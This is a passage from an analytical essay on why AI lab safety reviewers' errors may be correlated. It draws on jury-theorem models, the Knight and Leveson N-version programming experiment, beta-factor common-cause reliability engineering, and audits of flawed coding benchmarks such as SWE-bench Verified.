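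From this premise and conditional independence, they prove that larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that a case is easy (specific competence above one half) plus half the probability that specific competence is exactly one half. This limit is below 1 whenever some cases have specific competence at or below one half.

One of their illustrations has six kinds of case:

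| Specific competence | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 10% | 20% | 35% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

Each high value is more common than its mirror image, so the premise holds. A single voter is right 57% of the time, a majority of nine 61%, and a majority of a very large group 65%, which is the share of easy cases. Adding people raises accuracy by at most eight percentage points.

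If the premise fails, adding people can make the group less accurate. In another of their examples, half of all cases are easy, with a specific competence of 0.99, and half are difficult, with a specific competence of 0.49. A single voter is right 74% of the time, but a very large group is right only half the time because it gets nearly every difficult case wrong. Accuracy declines slowly, to 73.8% with nine voters and 63% with about a thousand. The premise also fails in the 80/20 example, where competence is 0.3 in a fifth of cases and never 0.7, so accuracy falls after thirteen reviewers.

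The premise concerns whether accuracy rises with group size, not how high it is. Suppose reviewers in the 80/20 example were right only 20% of the time on misleading evidence, as in Dietrich and List's model. The premise would hold, because an individual accuracy of 0.8 would be four times as common as 0.2, and the group's accuracy would rise with every pair of reviewers added. But the group would be less accurate at every size than the one with 0.3, whose accuracy peaks and then declines. A lab choosing between two committees should therefore compare their accuracy at the size it needs, even if only one satisfies the premise.

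Dietrich and Spiekermann think their theorem restores the importance of education and deliberation. There would be little reason to improve members' judgement if large groups were infallible, but a group whose accuracy is limited by the share of easy cases can improve by turning difficult cases into easy ones. A safety committee of nine is likely to benefit more from better evidence on the cases where reviewers tend to go wrong than from two more members.

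### Following an opinion leader

Reviewers can also err together because they defer to the same person. In a model that Philip Boland, Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong published in 1989, an opinion leader judges the case but does not vote. Each voter copies the leader with probability π and otherwise judges independently. The leader might be a respected chief scientist whose view is known before the vote.

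Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translates this model into a correlation. If the leader is right, a voter is right with probability π + (1 − π)*p*. If the leader is wrong, a voter can be right only by judging independently, which has probability (1 − π)*p*. The leader's judgement is a shared circumstance, so the covariance of two votes is again the variance of specific competence. The two probabilities differ by π. If the leader has the same competence *p* as the voters, the variance is π²*p*(1 − *p*), and dividing by *p*(1 − *p*) gives

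ρ = π².

Deference has to be fairly strong to produce much correlation. Two voters who each copy the leader 40% of the time have an error correlation of only 0.16.

With *p* = 0.7 and π = 0.4, each voter is right 82% of the time when the leader is right and 42% of the time when the leader is wrong. A majority of nine is right 98.8% of the time in the first case and 31.0% in the second. Its overall accuracy is therefore 0.7 × 0.988 + 0.3 × 0.310 = 0.784, the same as that of three independent voters. If the leader is one of the nine instead of an outsider, accuracy falls to 0.76.

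Nine is also the best size for this group. Accuracy falls to about 0.76 with 25 voters and 0.72 with 101, and a very large group is right 70% of the time, the same as the leader. A small group can overrule a mistaken leader if enough voters happen to judge independently and correctly. This becomes less likely as the group grows because, by the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes settles near 42% whenever the leader is wrong.

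A large group can correct the leader only if more than half its members are right when the leader is wrong, which requires (1 − π)*p* > ½. For *p* = 0.7, π must be below about 0.29, or ρ below about 0.08. Below that threshold, majority accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows, but even slightly above it, accuracy approaches only the leader's own competence. A small difference in deference can therefore greatly change the accuracy of a large electorate, though it would have little effect on that of a committee of nine.

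Deferring to a better judge can make a small group more accurate. Karge also covers leaders whose competence differs from the voters'. If the leader is right 90% of the time and the voters in the example still copy at a rate of 0.4, a majority of nine voters is right with probability 0.92, compared with 0.90 if they judged independently. A very large group would again do no better than the leader, at 0.90. Correlation lowers the group's accuracy, but copying a better judge raises each voter's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.78, and with nine voters the gain is slightly larger than the loss. Whether deference helps therefore depends on whom people follow, and a senior title at a lab is at best rough evidence of better judgment.

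### The effective number of votes

Both models specify where the correlation comes from. Often the source is unknown, and one can at most estimate how strongly pairs of voters' errors are correlated. The usual approach is then to calculate how many independent votes would be as informative as the correlated ones.

Suppose that *n* voters have the same competence *p* and every pair has the same error correlation ρ. If they were independent, the variance of the share of correct votes would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Each voter also has a covariance of ρ*p*(1 − *p*) with each of the *n* − 1 others, so the variance becomes

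[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

A group of *n** independent voters has the same variance if

*n** = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

This is the effective number of votes, which equals *n* at ρ = 0 and 1 at ρ = 1. As the group grows, it approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. *Odds Law* gives the example of a committee of a thousand with a correlation of 0.1, whose share of correct votes varies about as much as that of ten independent voters. Nine reviewers with ρ = 0.19 have an effective number of 3.6, and adding more reviewers could not raise it above 5.25. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler reached the analogous result in 1985 for experts who give numerical estimates instead of votes.

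*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the effective number to estimate majority accuracy. It treats the share of correct votes as following a bell curve centred on *p*, with the variance given above, and takes the area under the curve above one half as the estimate. For nine reviewers with *p* = 0.7 and ρ = 0.19, this gives 0.80, close to the 0.804 in the shared-evidence example.

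That success is partly luck, because other kinds of shared error can produce the same *p* and ρ, and then the estimate may be far off. The table below compares the shared-evidence example with two alternatives that have the same competence (0.70), error correlation (0.19) and effective number. In one, reviewers copy an equally competent leader about 44% of the time. In the other, the evidence never points the wrong way, but it is clear in only 36% of cases, where each reviewer is right with probability 0.967. In the other 64% it is murky, and that probability is 0.55.

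| Source of the correlation | 9 reviewers | 101 reviewers | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that is sometimes misleading | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| An opinion leader | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Evidence that is sometimes murky | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Estimate from the effective number | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The estimate is at most four percentage points too high with nine reviewers, but with very large groups it can be 14 points too high or 16 points too low. The group with murky evidence performs worst of the three with nine members and best with a hundred, because a slight advantage in the hard cases adds up only in a large group.

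The effective number works better for numerical estimates than for majority votes because the variance of an average directly measures its precision. The accuracy of a majority vote depends on how often the share of correct votes falls below one half, and two distributions of that share can have the same mean and variance but differ in how often this happens.

### The same correlation with different results

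Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, calculates the highest and lowest majority accuracy compatible with a given competence and correlation. If three voters each have *p* = 0.75 and every pair has a correlation of ρ = 0.2, their majority could be right anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time. Three independent voters would be right 84.4% of the time, so the same correlation can make the group less accurate than one voter or more accurate than an independent group.

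The reason lies in how errors combine within each vote. Two errors are enough to produce a wrong majority, so a third does no further damage. His two extreme cases are as follows:

| Number of correct votes | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 55% | 15% | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Best case | 45% | 45% | 0% | 10% | 90% |

In both the worst case and the best case, the voters make an average of 0.75 errors per decision. In the worst case, two voters often err together and outvote the third. In the best case, errors occur either singly, so the majority is still right, or all three at once, which is one more than a wrong majority needs. The correlation between each pair of voters is the same in both cases, and only the relation among all three differs.

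When only *p* and ρ are known, calculating a single accuracy figure requires an assumption about these higher-order relations. Kaniovski compares three methods. Assuming that there are no correlations beyond pairs gives an accuracy of 0.788. Choosing the maximum-entropy distribution, which is the most spread-out one that fits, gives 0.804. Choosing the distribution closest to independence by a least-squares measure gives 0.844, the same as independence. He proves that under this last method, correlation never affects the accuracy of a simple majority of equally competent voters. He concludes that we can learn little from pairwise correlations about how sensitive majority accuracy is to dependence.

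The earlier work he builds on gives sufficient conditions instead of exact values. In 1992, the political scientist Krishna Ladha showed that a majority still outperforms a single voter if the average correlation is below a limit that becomes stricter as the group grows. In Sven Berg's 1993 model, people vote in sequence, and each vote can shift the chances of the next. Braha and de Aguiar report in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) that strong positive correlation in Berg's model can prevent accuracy from approaching certainty.

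The effective number is still useful to a committee as a rough warning. A lab that finds an effective number of 3.6 among nine reviewers knows not to treat their votes as nine independent opinions. But even with an accurate estimate of ρ from past decisions, the lab could not calculate how often its majority is wrong. It would also need to know whether errors are usually shared by a few reviewers or by the whole group.

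### Errors that offset one another

Correlation can also be negative, so that one reviewer tends to be right when another is wrong. Kaniovski shows that negative correlation makes a competent group more reliable if there are no correlations beyond pairs. In an extreme case, three reviewers are each wrong on a different third of cases. Each is right two-thirds of the time, but no two are wrong together, so the majority is always right. With three independent reviewers of the same competence, the majority would be right 74% of the time.

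Equally competent reviewers who respond in the same way to shared circumstances cannot have negatively correlated errors, because the covariance equals a variance, which is never negative. Negative correlation requires the circumstances to affect reviewers differently. Suppose half of all cases involve one kind of evidence and half another. Type A reviewers are right 90% of the time on the first kind and 50% on the second, and type B reviewers are the reverse. All are right 70% of the time overall, but the errors of two reviewers of the same type have a correlation of ρ = 0.19, and those of two reviewers of different types have ρ = −0.19.

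A majority of nine type A reviewers is right 75% of the time, because it does no better than chance on the second kind of evidence. A majority of five type A and four type B reviewers is right 92% of the time, slightly more often than a majority of nine independent reviewers, which is right 90% of the time. According to Braha and de Aguiar, Ladha similarly found that negative correlation between groups of voters can raise majority accuracy even when some voters are poorly informed.

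The errors of a group can be only so negatively correlated. If one reviewer is right exactly when a second is wrong, a third must agree with one of them on every question. For *n* voters with the same correlation between every pair, ρ cannot be lower than −1/(*n* − 1), or −0.125 for nine reviewers, because the variance of the share of correct votes would otherwise be negative. Negative correlation also does not guarantee accuracy. Kaniovski finds that when three voters are each right half the time and ρ = −0.2, their majority can be right between 40% and 60% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes negative correlation as rare, and a committee that wants it would have to choose members whose mistakes are known to differ.

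### Are very large groups infallible?

Condorcet's theorem implies that a majority of 100,000 independent voters who are each right 51% of the time would choose correctly with a probability of about 0.99999999987. Dietrich and Spiekermann calculate this figure to show that the conclusion is implausible, since large electorates plainly make mistakes about facts, and they blame the independence premise. The Stanford entry suggests more generally that theorems that imply infallibility can be read as arguments against their own premises.

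Correlation alone does not rule out near-certainty. Bezalel Peleg and Shmuel Zamir found broad necessary and sufficient conditions in 2012 for groups with correlated votes to satisfy the jury theorem. Marcus Pivato showed in 2017 that large groups can still find the truth if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. By the variance formula, as a group grows and its average correlation approaches zero, so does the variance of the share of correct votes. A majority of competent voters then becomes almost certain to be right, as it does when they are independent.

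Pivato's condition can hold when people influence only those near them. Suppose reviewers work in teams of three, with an error correlation of 0.5 within each team and none between teams. Each reviewer's errors are correlated with those of only two others, however many teams there are, so the effective number of independent votes is always half the number of reviewers. It is 4.5 for nine reviewers and 49.5 for 99, and it grows without limit as teams are added. If every team also receives the same test report, and the report's quality varies, the average correlation no longer approaches zero as the group grows.

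The dispute is therefore less about the mathematics than about whether voters share a common cause that can mislead all of them. A group can tolerate common causes that only make a case harder, as in the murky-evidence example, because specific competence stays above one half, but adding members cannot overcome a cause that pushes specific competence below one half.

The Stanford entry considers one possible exception, in which each new voter brings new evidence. For example, doctors might each run a separate test for a virus on the same patient and decide only on their own result. If each test is more likely to be right than wrong, and the results are independent given the patient's true condition, the majority of a large enough group of doctors would almost certainly be right. According to the entry, this is doubtful in practice, because some feature of the patient's physiology might make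 all the tests unreliable. A lab that gave every reviewer a separate test would have a similar problem, because all the tests would examine the same model, and a feature of the model that hid a dangerous ability from one test might hide it from the others.

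## Shared training: experts who learned the same methods miss the same things

Reviewers who learned the same methods might read results the same way, even if the lab gave each of them a separate test. Training teaches them which signs of danger to look for and which to ignore, and it gives them a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and by what steps. Suppose all of a lab's biology reviewers learned that novices fail to make pathogens because they lack hands-on laboratory skill, and that better instructions hardly help. If a new model is unusually good at coaching people through practical steps, all of these reviewers may underestimate the risk, even if they never discuss the case. Their training has lowered their specific competence on the same kind of case, so their errors are correlated.

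Safety committees provide little data on whether experts with the same training miss the same things, because they judge few models and rarely learn whether they were right. The best-known experiment on whether people working separately make the same mistakes comes from software engineering, where engineers can run a program a million times and check every answer.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

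In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, all the versions are run, and the majority output is used. The idea dates from 1978, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports new interest in it because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. Its appeal depends on Condorcet's assumption that errors are independent. Under that assumption, if three versions each fail once in a thousand runs, the majority fails about three times in a million.

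The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to fire an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work and answered their questions by email. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, because a shared set would have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

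Six of the 27 versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced at these failure rates. On two of those cases, eight versions failed together. One Virginia version failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine version failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

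Some of the mistakes look like gaps in education. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot to test for 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to a poor grasp of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification.

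The experiment is weaker evidence about schooling than these examples suggest. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved versions from both universities, so a common teacher or course cannot explain them. The most experienced programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as other participants. Either programmers everywhere learned much the same things, or parts of the problem were hard for anyone, and the experiment could not show which. In both cases, a lab that recruits from many universities should not assume its reviewers' errors are independent.

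Reviewers can also share a mistaken belief but rarely make errors on the same cases. Four programmers made the cosine mistake, but it caused two versions to fail on the same case only eight times in a million. Versions with seemingly unrelated faults also failed on the same cases, and Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) offered a model of why in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. A lab therefore could not learn how correlated its reviewers' errors are by asking whether they hold the same beliefs.

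### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They objected that the programmers were students working on a small task, that 200 acceptance cases were too few, and that Knight and Leveson had not imposed a disciplined development method. They also pointed to their own experiment with six versions in six programming languages, in which they removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and found only one identical pair.

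Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, since versions with different faults can fail together, and that the UCLA group had never tested for independence. Their programs averaged 554 lines and the UCLA program in the same language had 1,288, both tiny by industrial standards. Their versions were also more reliable than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. On the use of students, they could only conjecture that professionals might make more similar errors than students, whose work is likely to vary more at random.

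Knight and Leveson's best answer to their critics was a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of those critics. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports tests of 20 versions from four universities on 921,000 cases, and it also rejects the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. This doesn't settle how professionals would do on a large system, and Knight and Leveson had said from the start that their result might not extend to other programs.

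Voting still reduced the failure rate more than tenfold. The average version failed about seven times in 10,000 cases, and the average majority of three failed about four times in 100,000. If failures had been independent, the reduction would have been several hundredfold. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that some majorities of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions. The experiment therefore supports having more than one reviewer, but not expecting the accuracy that the jury theorem predicts for independent errors.

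### Why separate work produces joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this could happen. They imagine a population of programmers and define the difficulty of an input *x*, written θ(*x*), as the share of that population whose programs would fail on it. If two programmers drawn at random work separately, both programs fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². The probability that both fail on an input drawn at random is the average of this square:

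E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

This is the covariance result from the previous section, stated for errors instead of correct answers, so θ is one minus specific competence. The variance of θ is again the amount by which the probability that two experts both err exceeds what it would be if their errors were independent.

Littlewood and colleagues give a small example. A program faces five inputs, one of which makes up 99% of its use and never causes a failure. The other four are rare, and the probability that a program fails on them ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. A single program fails 0.58% of the time. Two programs written separately fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times the 0.0034% expected if their failures were independent. If the first program fails, the probability that the second also fails rises from 0.58% to 64%, because the first failure is strong evidence that the input was hard.

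Eckhardt and Lee stress that a low error rate does not show that errors are independent, because independence depends on how much difficulty varies from input to input. In one of their illustrations, each version of a program fails only twice in 10,000 runs. Taking the majority of five versions cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold, whereas independence predicts a cut of more than a hundred-thousandfold. Reaching one failure in a billion takes 17 versions instead of five. Reviewers who are rarely wrong may likewise make most of their errors together.

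In the model, the difficulty of a case depends on the reviewers' training as well as on the case itself. A case that is hard for people who learned one method may be easy for people who learned another. When all the reviewers on a committee have the same background, they are drawn from a narrow population, and the cases that are hard for that population are hard for all of them.

### People who learned different methods

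Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to two populations that use different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. One program from each population fails on the same random input with probability

E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

If the covariance is negative, the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would, as the type A and type B reviewers in the previous section did.

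Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. Littlewood and Miller estimated a positive correlation from the Knight and Leveson data. They found a negative one in a separate experiment with deliberately planted errors, but the later review calls that case rather contrived.

Different methods can still help when the covariance is positive. Expanding the square of θ_A − θ_B and rearranging gives

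E[θ_A θ_B] = ½E[θ_A²] + ½E[θ_B²] − ½E[(θ_A − θ_B)²].

The first two terms are the average joint failure rate of two pairs that each use a single method. The last term is how much mixing reduces that rate, and it grows with the difference between the methods' difficulties. A mixed pair is never worse than the average of an AA pair and a BB pair, but it can be worse than the better of them. If reviewers trained in A have a 10% chance of being wrong on every case and those trained in B a 30% chance, two A reviewers are both wrong 1% of the time and a mixed pair 3%. Littlewood and colleagues also describe the opposite possibility, in which two mediocre but very different methods together outperform the two best ones.

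The effect of mixing methods is harder to predict for majority votes than for pairs. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix when two of three versions must be right, and mixing can even do harm. Suppose that 15% of cases are unusual and fall into three equally common kinds. Reviewers trained in method A miss kinds 1 and 2, B reviewers miss kinds 2 and 3, and C reviewers miss kinds 1 and 3. All of them are right on every other case, so each is wrong 10% of the time. A committee of three A reviewers is also wrong 10% of the time. A committee with one of each is wrong 15% of the time, because on every unusual case two members are wrong and outvote the third. Mixing lowers the correlation between any two members' errors from 1 to 0.44, yet the majority is wrong more often. The case is artificial, but it shows that a chair who wants variety in training needs some idea of what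 people trained in each method miss.

### Human experts' estimates

Research on correlated human experts mostly concerns numerical estimates. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) collects figures from earlier studies for the correlation between experts' opinions, not between their errors. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising sales from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Forecasts by other groups of experts had correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economics, and 0.84 to 0.97 in sport.

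Broomell and Budescu model an expert's estimate as a weighted average of the available cues (pieces of evidence) plus random noise. The correlation between two experts then depends on the number of cues, how strongly the cues are correlated, how unevenly each expert weights them, how similar the two sets of weights are, and how noisy their estimates are. Training mainly affects the weights, because it teaches people which cues to take seriously.

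In this model, the weights experts give to cues often matter less than one might expect. Suppose two experts see the same two uncorrelated cues. One gives them weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and the other does the reverse. Without noise, their estimates still have a correlation of 0.8, which rises to 0.93 if the cues themselves have a correlation of 0.5. Broomell and Budescu conclude that the correlation among the cues is the central influence. Reviewers with different training may therefore reach similar answers if they consult the same evidence and only weight it differently. Differences in training matter more when they lead people to look at evidence that others ignore.

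Writers on expert judgement have long named common training as a source of correlation, but usually as a plausible assumption. Booker and Meyer (1988), in *Sources of and effects of interexpert correlation*, looked for it in data at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They found that experts' estimates were related to the techniques they used, including their algorithms and assumptions, and not to any feature of their professional backgrounds. This is a single, old study, but it fits the joint failures between the two universities and suggests that a chair should ask how reviewers reach their answers before asking where they studied.

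*Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* compares averaging several experts' estimates of how strongly quantities are related with averaging one expert's estimates from several methods. Adding experts generally improved the estimates much more, so people who use the same method evidently still differ in useful ways.

### Safety staff at AI labs

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how far shared training correlates the errors of safety reviewers at an AI lab. Useful data would include where the reviewers studied, how many came from the same doctoral groups or fellowship programmes, and how often they had moved between labs. Some careers are public. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and Jan Leike co-led a safety team at OpenAI before he joined Anthropic in 2024. A lab that asks a rival's staff for a second opinion may therefore be asking people who learned the same methods,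 but a few well-known careers are not enough to estimate the overlap on any one committee. OpenAI draws its Safety Advisory Group from different functions of the company, but that is little evidence of how its members learned to judge a dangerous capability.

Good records of reviewers' backgrounds would only partly fill the gap, because Booker and Meyer's result implies that background may be a poor guide to method. Surveys that compare lab staff with outside experts would also leave the main question open, because lab staff who agreed with one another more than outsiders did might share a blind spot or might simply know more about the models. Distinguishing the two requires cases with known answers. Until someone collects them, any estimate of how much of a committee's error correlation comes from training is a guess.

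### When common training is worth its cost

A lab could reasonably reply that it wants its reviewers to share their training because the training makes them better. It would not want a committee of self-taught biologists just because their errors were independent. Software engineers face a similar trade-off when they test several versions of the same program. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyses how debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse.

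The covariance result shows when the accuracy gained from shared training outweighs the harm from shared errors. For example, nine reviewers with no training in common might each be right 70% of the time and err independently. Nine who all took the same excellent course might each be right 95% of the time on most cases but only 15% of the time on one kind of case, the course's blind spot. The table shows what happens as the blind spot grows.

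| Reviewers | Each reviewer right | Two reviewers both wrong | Majority of nine right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No common training | 70% | 9.0% | 90.1% |
| Common training, blind spot 5% of cases | 91% | 3.9% | 95.0% |
| Common training, blind spot 10% of cases | 87% | 7.5% | 90.1% |
| Common training, blind spot 15% of cases | 83% | 11.1% | 85.1% |

The figures for two reviewers come from the formula above. With a blind spot of 5%, for example, the average error rate is 0.09 and the variance of difficulty is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.8² = 0.0304, so both are wrong with probability 0.0081 + 0.0304 = 0.0385. The error correlation is 0.37, yet the trained reviewers are wrong together less than half as often as the independent ones. A high correlation is therefore no reason to reject the training, because how often two reviewers are wrong together also depends on how often each is wrong.

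The training makes a majority vote of nine reviewers more accurate only if the blind spot covers less than about 10% of cases. At about 10%, each trained reviewer is right 17 percentage points more often than an untrained one, but the majority is no more accurate. As with misleading evidence in the previous section, the size of the blind spot determines the majority's error rate.

The break-even point depends on the size of the committee. A single trained reviewer is better than a single untrained one in every row of the table. With a majority of three, training helps until the blind spot reaches about 22% of cases, but with a majority of 25, it helps only if the blind spot stays below 2%. A large independent group corrects so many individual mistakes that better individual judgement adds little, while a shared blind spot still does just as much harm.

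This comparison makes the training look somewhat worse than it is, because untrained reviewers would also find some cases harder than others, so their errors would not be independent. Their majority would probably be right less than 90% of the time, so a common course could have a larger blind spot and still be worth taking.

A lab can also keep most of the benefit by using two good courses with different blind spots. Suppose each course misses a different 10% of cases, and five reviewers take one course and four take the other. Each reviewer is still right 87% of the time, but the majority is right about 93.5% of the time, compared with 90.1% if all nine take the same course. Most of the remaining errors occur in the 10% of cases that the five reviewers' course misses, because those five are a majority and outvote the other four in about half of them.

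## Shared evaluation tools: one flawed test reaches every vote

Reviewers who learned different methods can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same measurements. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, share measurements when they all read one Capabilities Report.

### From test to vote

Information about a model reaches a reviewer in several steps. Staff choose a test set, a collection of tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability. They choose an elicitation method, meaning the prompts, tools and version of the model used to draw out its best performance. A program called a scoring script checks the model's attempts and counts the successes. Staff then summarise the scores in a report.

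Suppose a test set has 100 tasks, and a score of 50 or more indicates that the model may have crossed a capability threshold. With the best tools the model could solve 70 tasks, but the testers' tools let it solve only 60. The scoring script wrongly fails one correct solution in five, so the reported score is 48. Nine careful reviewers see this score and conclude that the model is below the threshold. Either mistake alone would have left the score above 50, at 60 or 56.

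If one of nine reviewers misreads an evaluation report, the other eight can outvote that person, but an error in the scoring script gives all nine the same wrong score. Adding reviewers who read the same report helps catch misreadings but doesn't check whether the score is correct.

Even a hundred reviewers who read only the score would not find the script's mistakes, but a single reviewer who reads the failed attempts can. In the example, the script failed 52 attempts, 12 of which were correct. A reviewer who examined ten of the 52, chosen at random, would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one wrongly failed solution.

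### The beta factor

Reliability engineers, led by the nuclear industry, have studied this problem for decades. Designers install several copies of a safety device so that the system still works if one fails, but a shared cause can disable them all. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen describe two pressure sensors connected to one tap. If solids plug the tap, or someone miscalibrates both sensors, neither detects high pressure, so the second sensor adds no protection.

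K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model of such failures in 1975, and it is perhaps still the most common one. It divides a component's failure rate λ (lambda) into a part that affects only that component and a part, λ_C, that affects all the copies at once. The beta factor is the shared part as a fraction of the whole:

β = λ_C / λ.

If β = 0.1, one failure in ten hits every copy.

Suppose each sensor fails about once in 50 years, and nobody notices until the yearly test. A single sensor is then out of order about 1% of the time. Rausand and Lundteigen give approximate formulas for how often a group of sensors is out of order, where τ (tau) is the time between tests:

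- For two sensors, either of which can raise the alarm, the probability is [(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2.
- For three sensors, two of which must agree, it is [(1 − β)λτ]² + βλτ/2.

The first term covers separate failures that coincide, and the second covers failures with a common cause. With λτ = 0.02 and β = 0.1, the two-sensor group is out of order 0.011% + 0.1% of the time, and the three-sensor group 0.032% + 0.1%. Rausand and Lundteigen note that the common-cause term is the same under both voting rules. It accounts for 90% of the first group's failures and 76% of the second's, so a better voting rule could remove only a small part of the risk.

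The model also fits a committee if β is the share of each reviewer's errors that come from something that makes everyone wrong, such as a false score. If each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, a majority is wrong this often:

| β | 3 reviewers | 9 reviewers | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0.09% | 0% |
| 1% | 2.8% | 0.19% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 1.06% | 1% |
| 30% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 3% |

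At β = 10%, the common cause makes everyone wrong in 1% of cases, and in the remaining cases each reviewer errs independently about 9.1% of the time. A majority of nine is then wrong about twelve times as often as it would be if the reviewers were independent, although the error correlation between any two reviewers is only 0.09. The common cause accounts for a tenth of each reviewer's errors but about 95% of the majority's, and adding reviewers can remove only the other 5%.

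Engineers estimate β from failure data, expert judgement or checklists. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard on functional safety, gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors, and one that Humphreys proposed in 1987 goes up to 30% for the worst designs. Rausand and Lundteigen criticise the IEC checklist for, among other things, ambiguous questions and scores that seem arbitrary. These values don't carry over to a safety committee. But engineers look for features that components share, such as software, procedures and staff, and reviewers who all read one report largely depend on the same software, procedures and staff.

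The model is too pessimistic in assuming that a common cause makes every component fail, since a misleading report may not fool every reviewer. In the earlier example, where the evidence was misleading in a fifth of cases, each reviewer was still right in 30% of those cases.

Rausand and Lundteigen separate the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, the common feature that exposes several components to it. In a launch review, the root cause might be a bug in the scoring script, and the coupling factor is that everyone reads the resulting score. Fixing the bug makes each reviewer more accurate, so it would help even if there were only one reviewer. Giving reviewers results from different tests makes them less likely to be wrong together, though it doesn't make any of them individually more accurate.

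### Faulty questions and leaked answers

The best-documented flaws in a shared test are those in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers widely used to compare their models. For each problem, a model must fix a bug in an existing program, and hidden tests check the fix. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company built the set in 2024 by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and filter out the flawed ones.

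In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 problems, out of the 500, that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the solution that the description did not specify. One test, for example, relied on a new function whose name the description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

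The 59.4% applies only to problems that models often failed, not to the whole set. Even so, the 82 faulty problems are 16% of all 500. If no model could honestly pass any of them, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. A reviewer might have taken this slowdown as a sign that the models were close to the limit of their ability, when the faulty problems may have been holding their scores down.

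The audit also found that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original corrections or exact details of the problem descriptions for some tasks, so each must have seen them in training. Because faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, nobody can tell from a score alone whether it understates or overstates a model's ability.

Three independent experts reviewed each problem, but these faults still got into the set. The 2026 audit used more reviewers and also had a record of the problems that a strong model kept failing, which the first review lacked. OpenAI doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages, but the record gave the auditors new evidence about where to look.

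OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI says it uses such results in deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, so these faults could have affected a launch decision, though the company doesn't describe one that they changed.

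In the second audit, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken. The engineers formed an opinion before they saw the automated analysis, which helps keep judgements independent. But neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both would have missed any fault that the filter missed, and their agreement is evidence only about the flagged tasks.

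### Three scores for one model

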